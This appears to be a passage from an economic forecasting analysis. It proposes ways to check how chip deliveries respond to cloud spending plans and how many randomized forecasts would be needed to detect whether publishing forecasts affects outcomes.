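Cloud companies raised their spending plans between May and October 2026, so in 2027 anyone will be able to check how much chip output responded. The check compares the deliveries that chipmakers had scheduled in May with their actual deliveries 6, 12 and 24 months later. Dividing the percentage change in deliveries by the percentage change in planned spending gives a rough measure of how much output responds to demand. If the earlier estimates are right, deliveries in the first six months should be no more than about 4% above schedule, with a clear increase only in 2028. Deliveries 10% above schedule by spring 2027 would be strong evidence against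 the estimates, if the increase came from extra wafers rather than better chips.

Comparing the same product in slack and tight markets would help too. Memory makers had spare capacity in 2023 and almost none in 2026, so the same rise in expected demand should have raised output much faster in 2023 than in 2026.

In principle, the cleanest way to test whether publishing a forecast changes the outcome is to publish some forecasts at random, withhold others and compare the results. A forecasting organisation could do this for many small quantities, such as the capacity of individual data centres. If outcomes normally vary by about 10% for other reasons, detecting an average effect of 1% would take nearly 1,600 forecasts in each group, assuming a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding the effect. Detecting an effect of 5% would take only about 63. Such an experiment could therefore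 rule out a strong reaction with fairly few forecasts, but it could hardly distinguish a very weak reaction from none.
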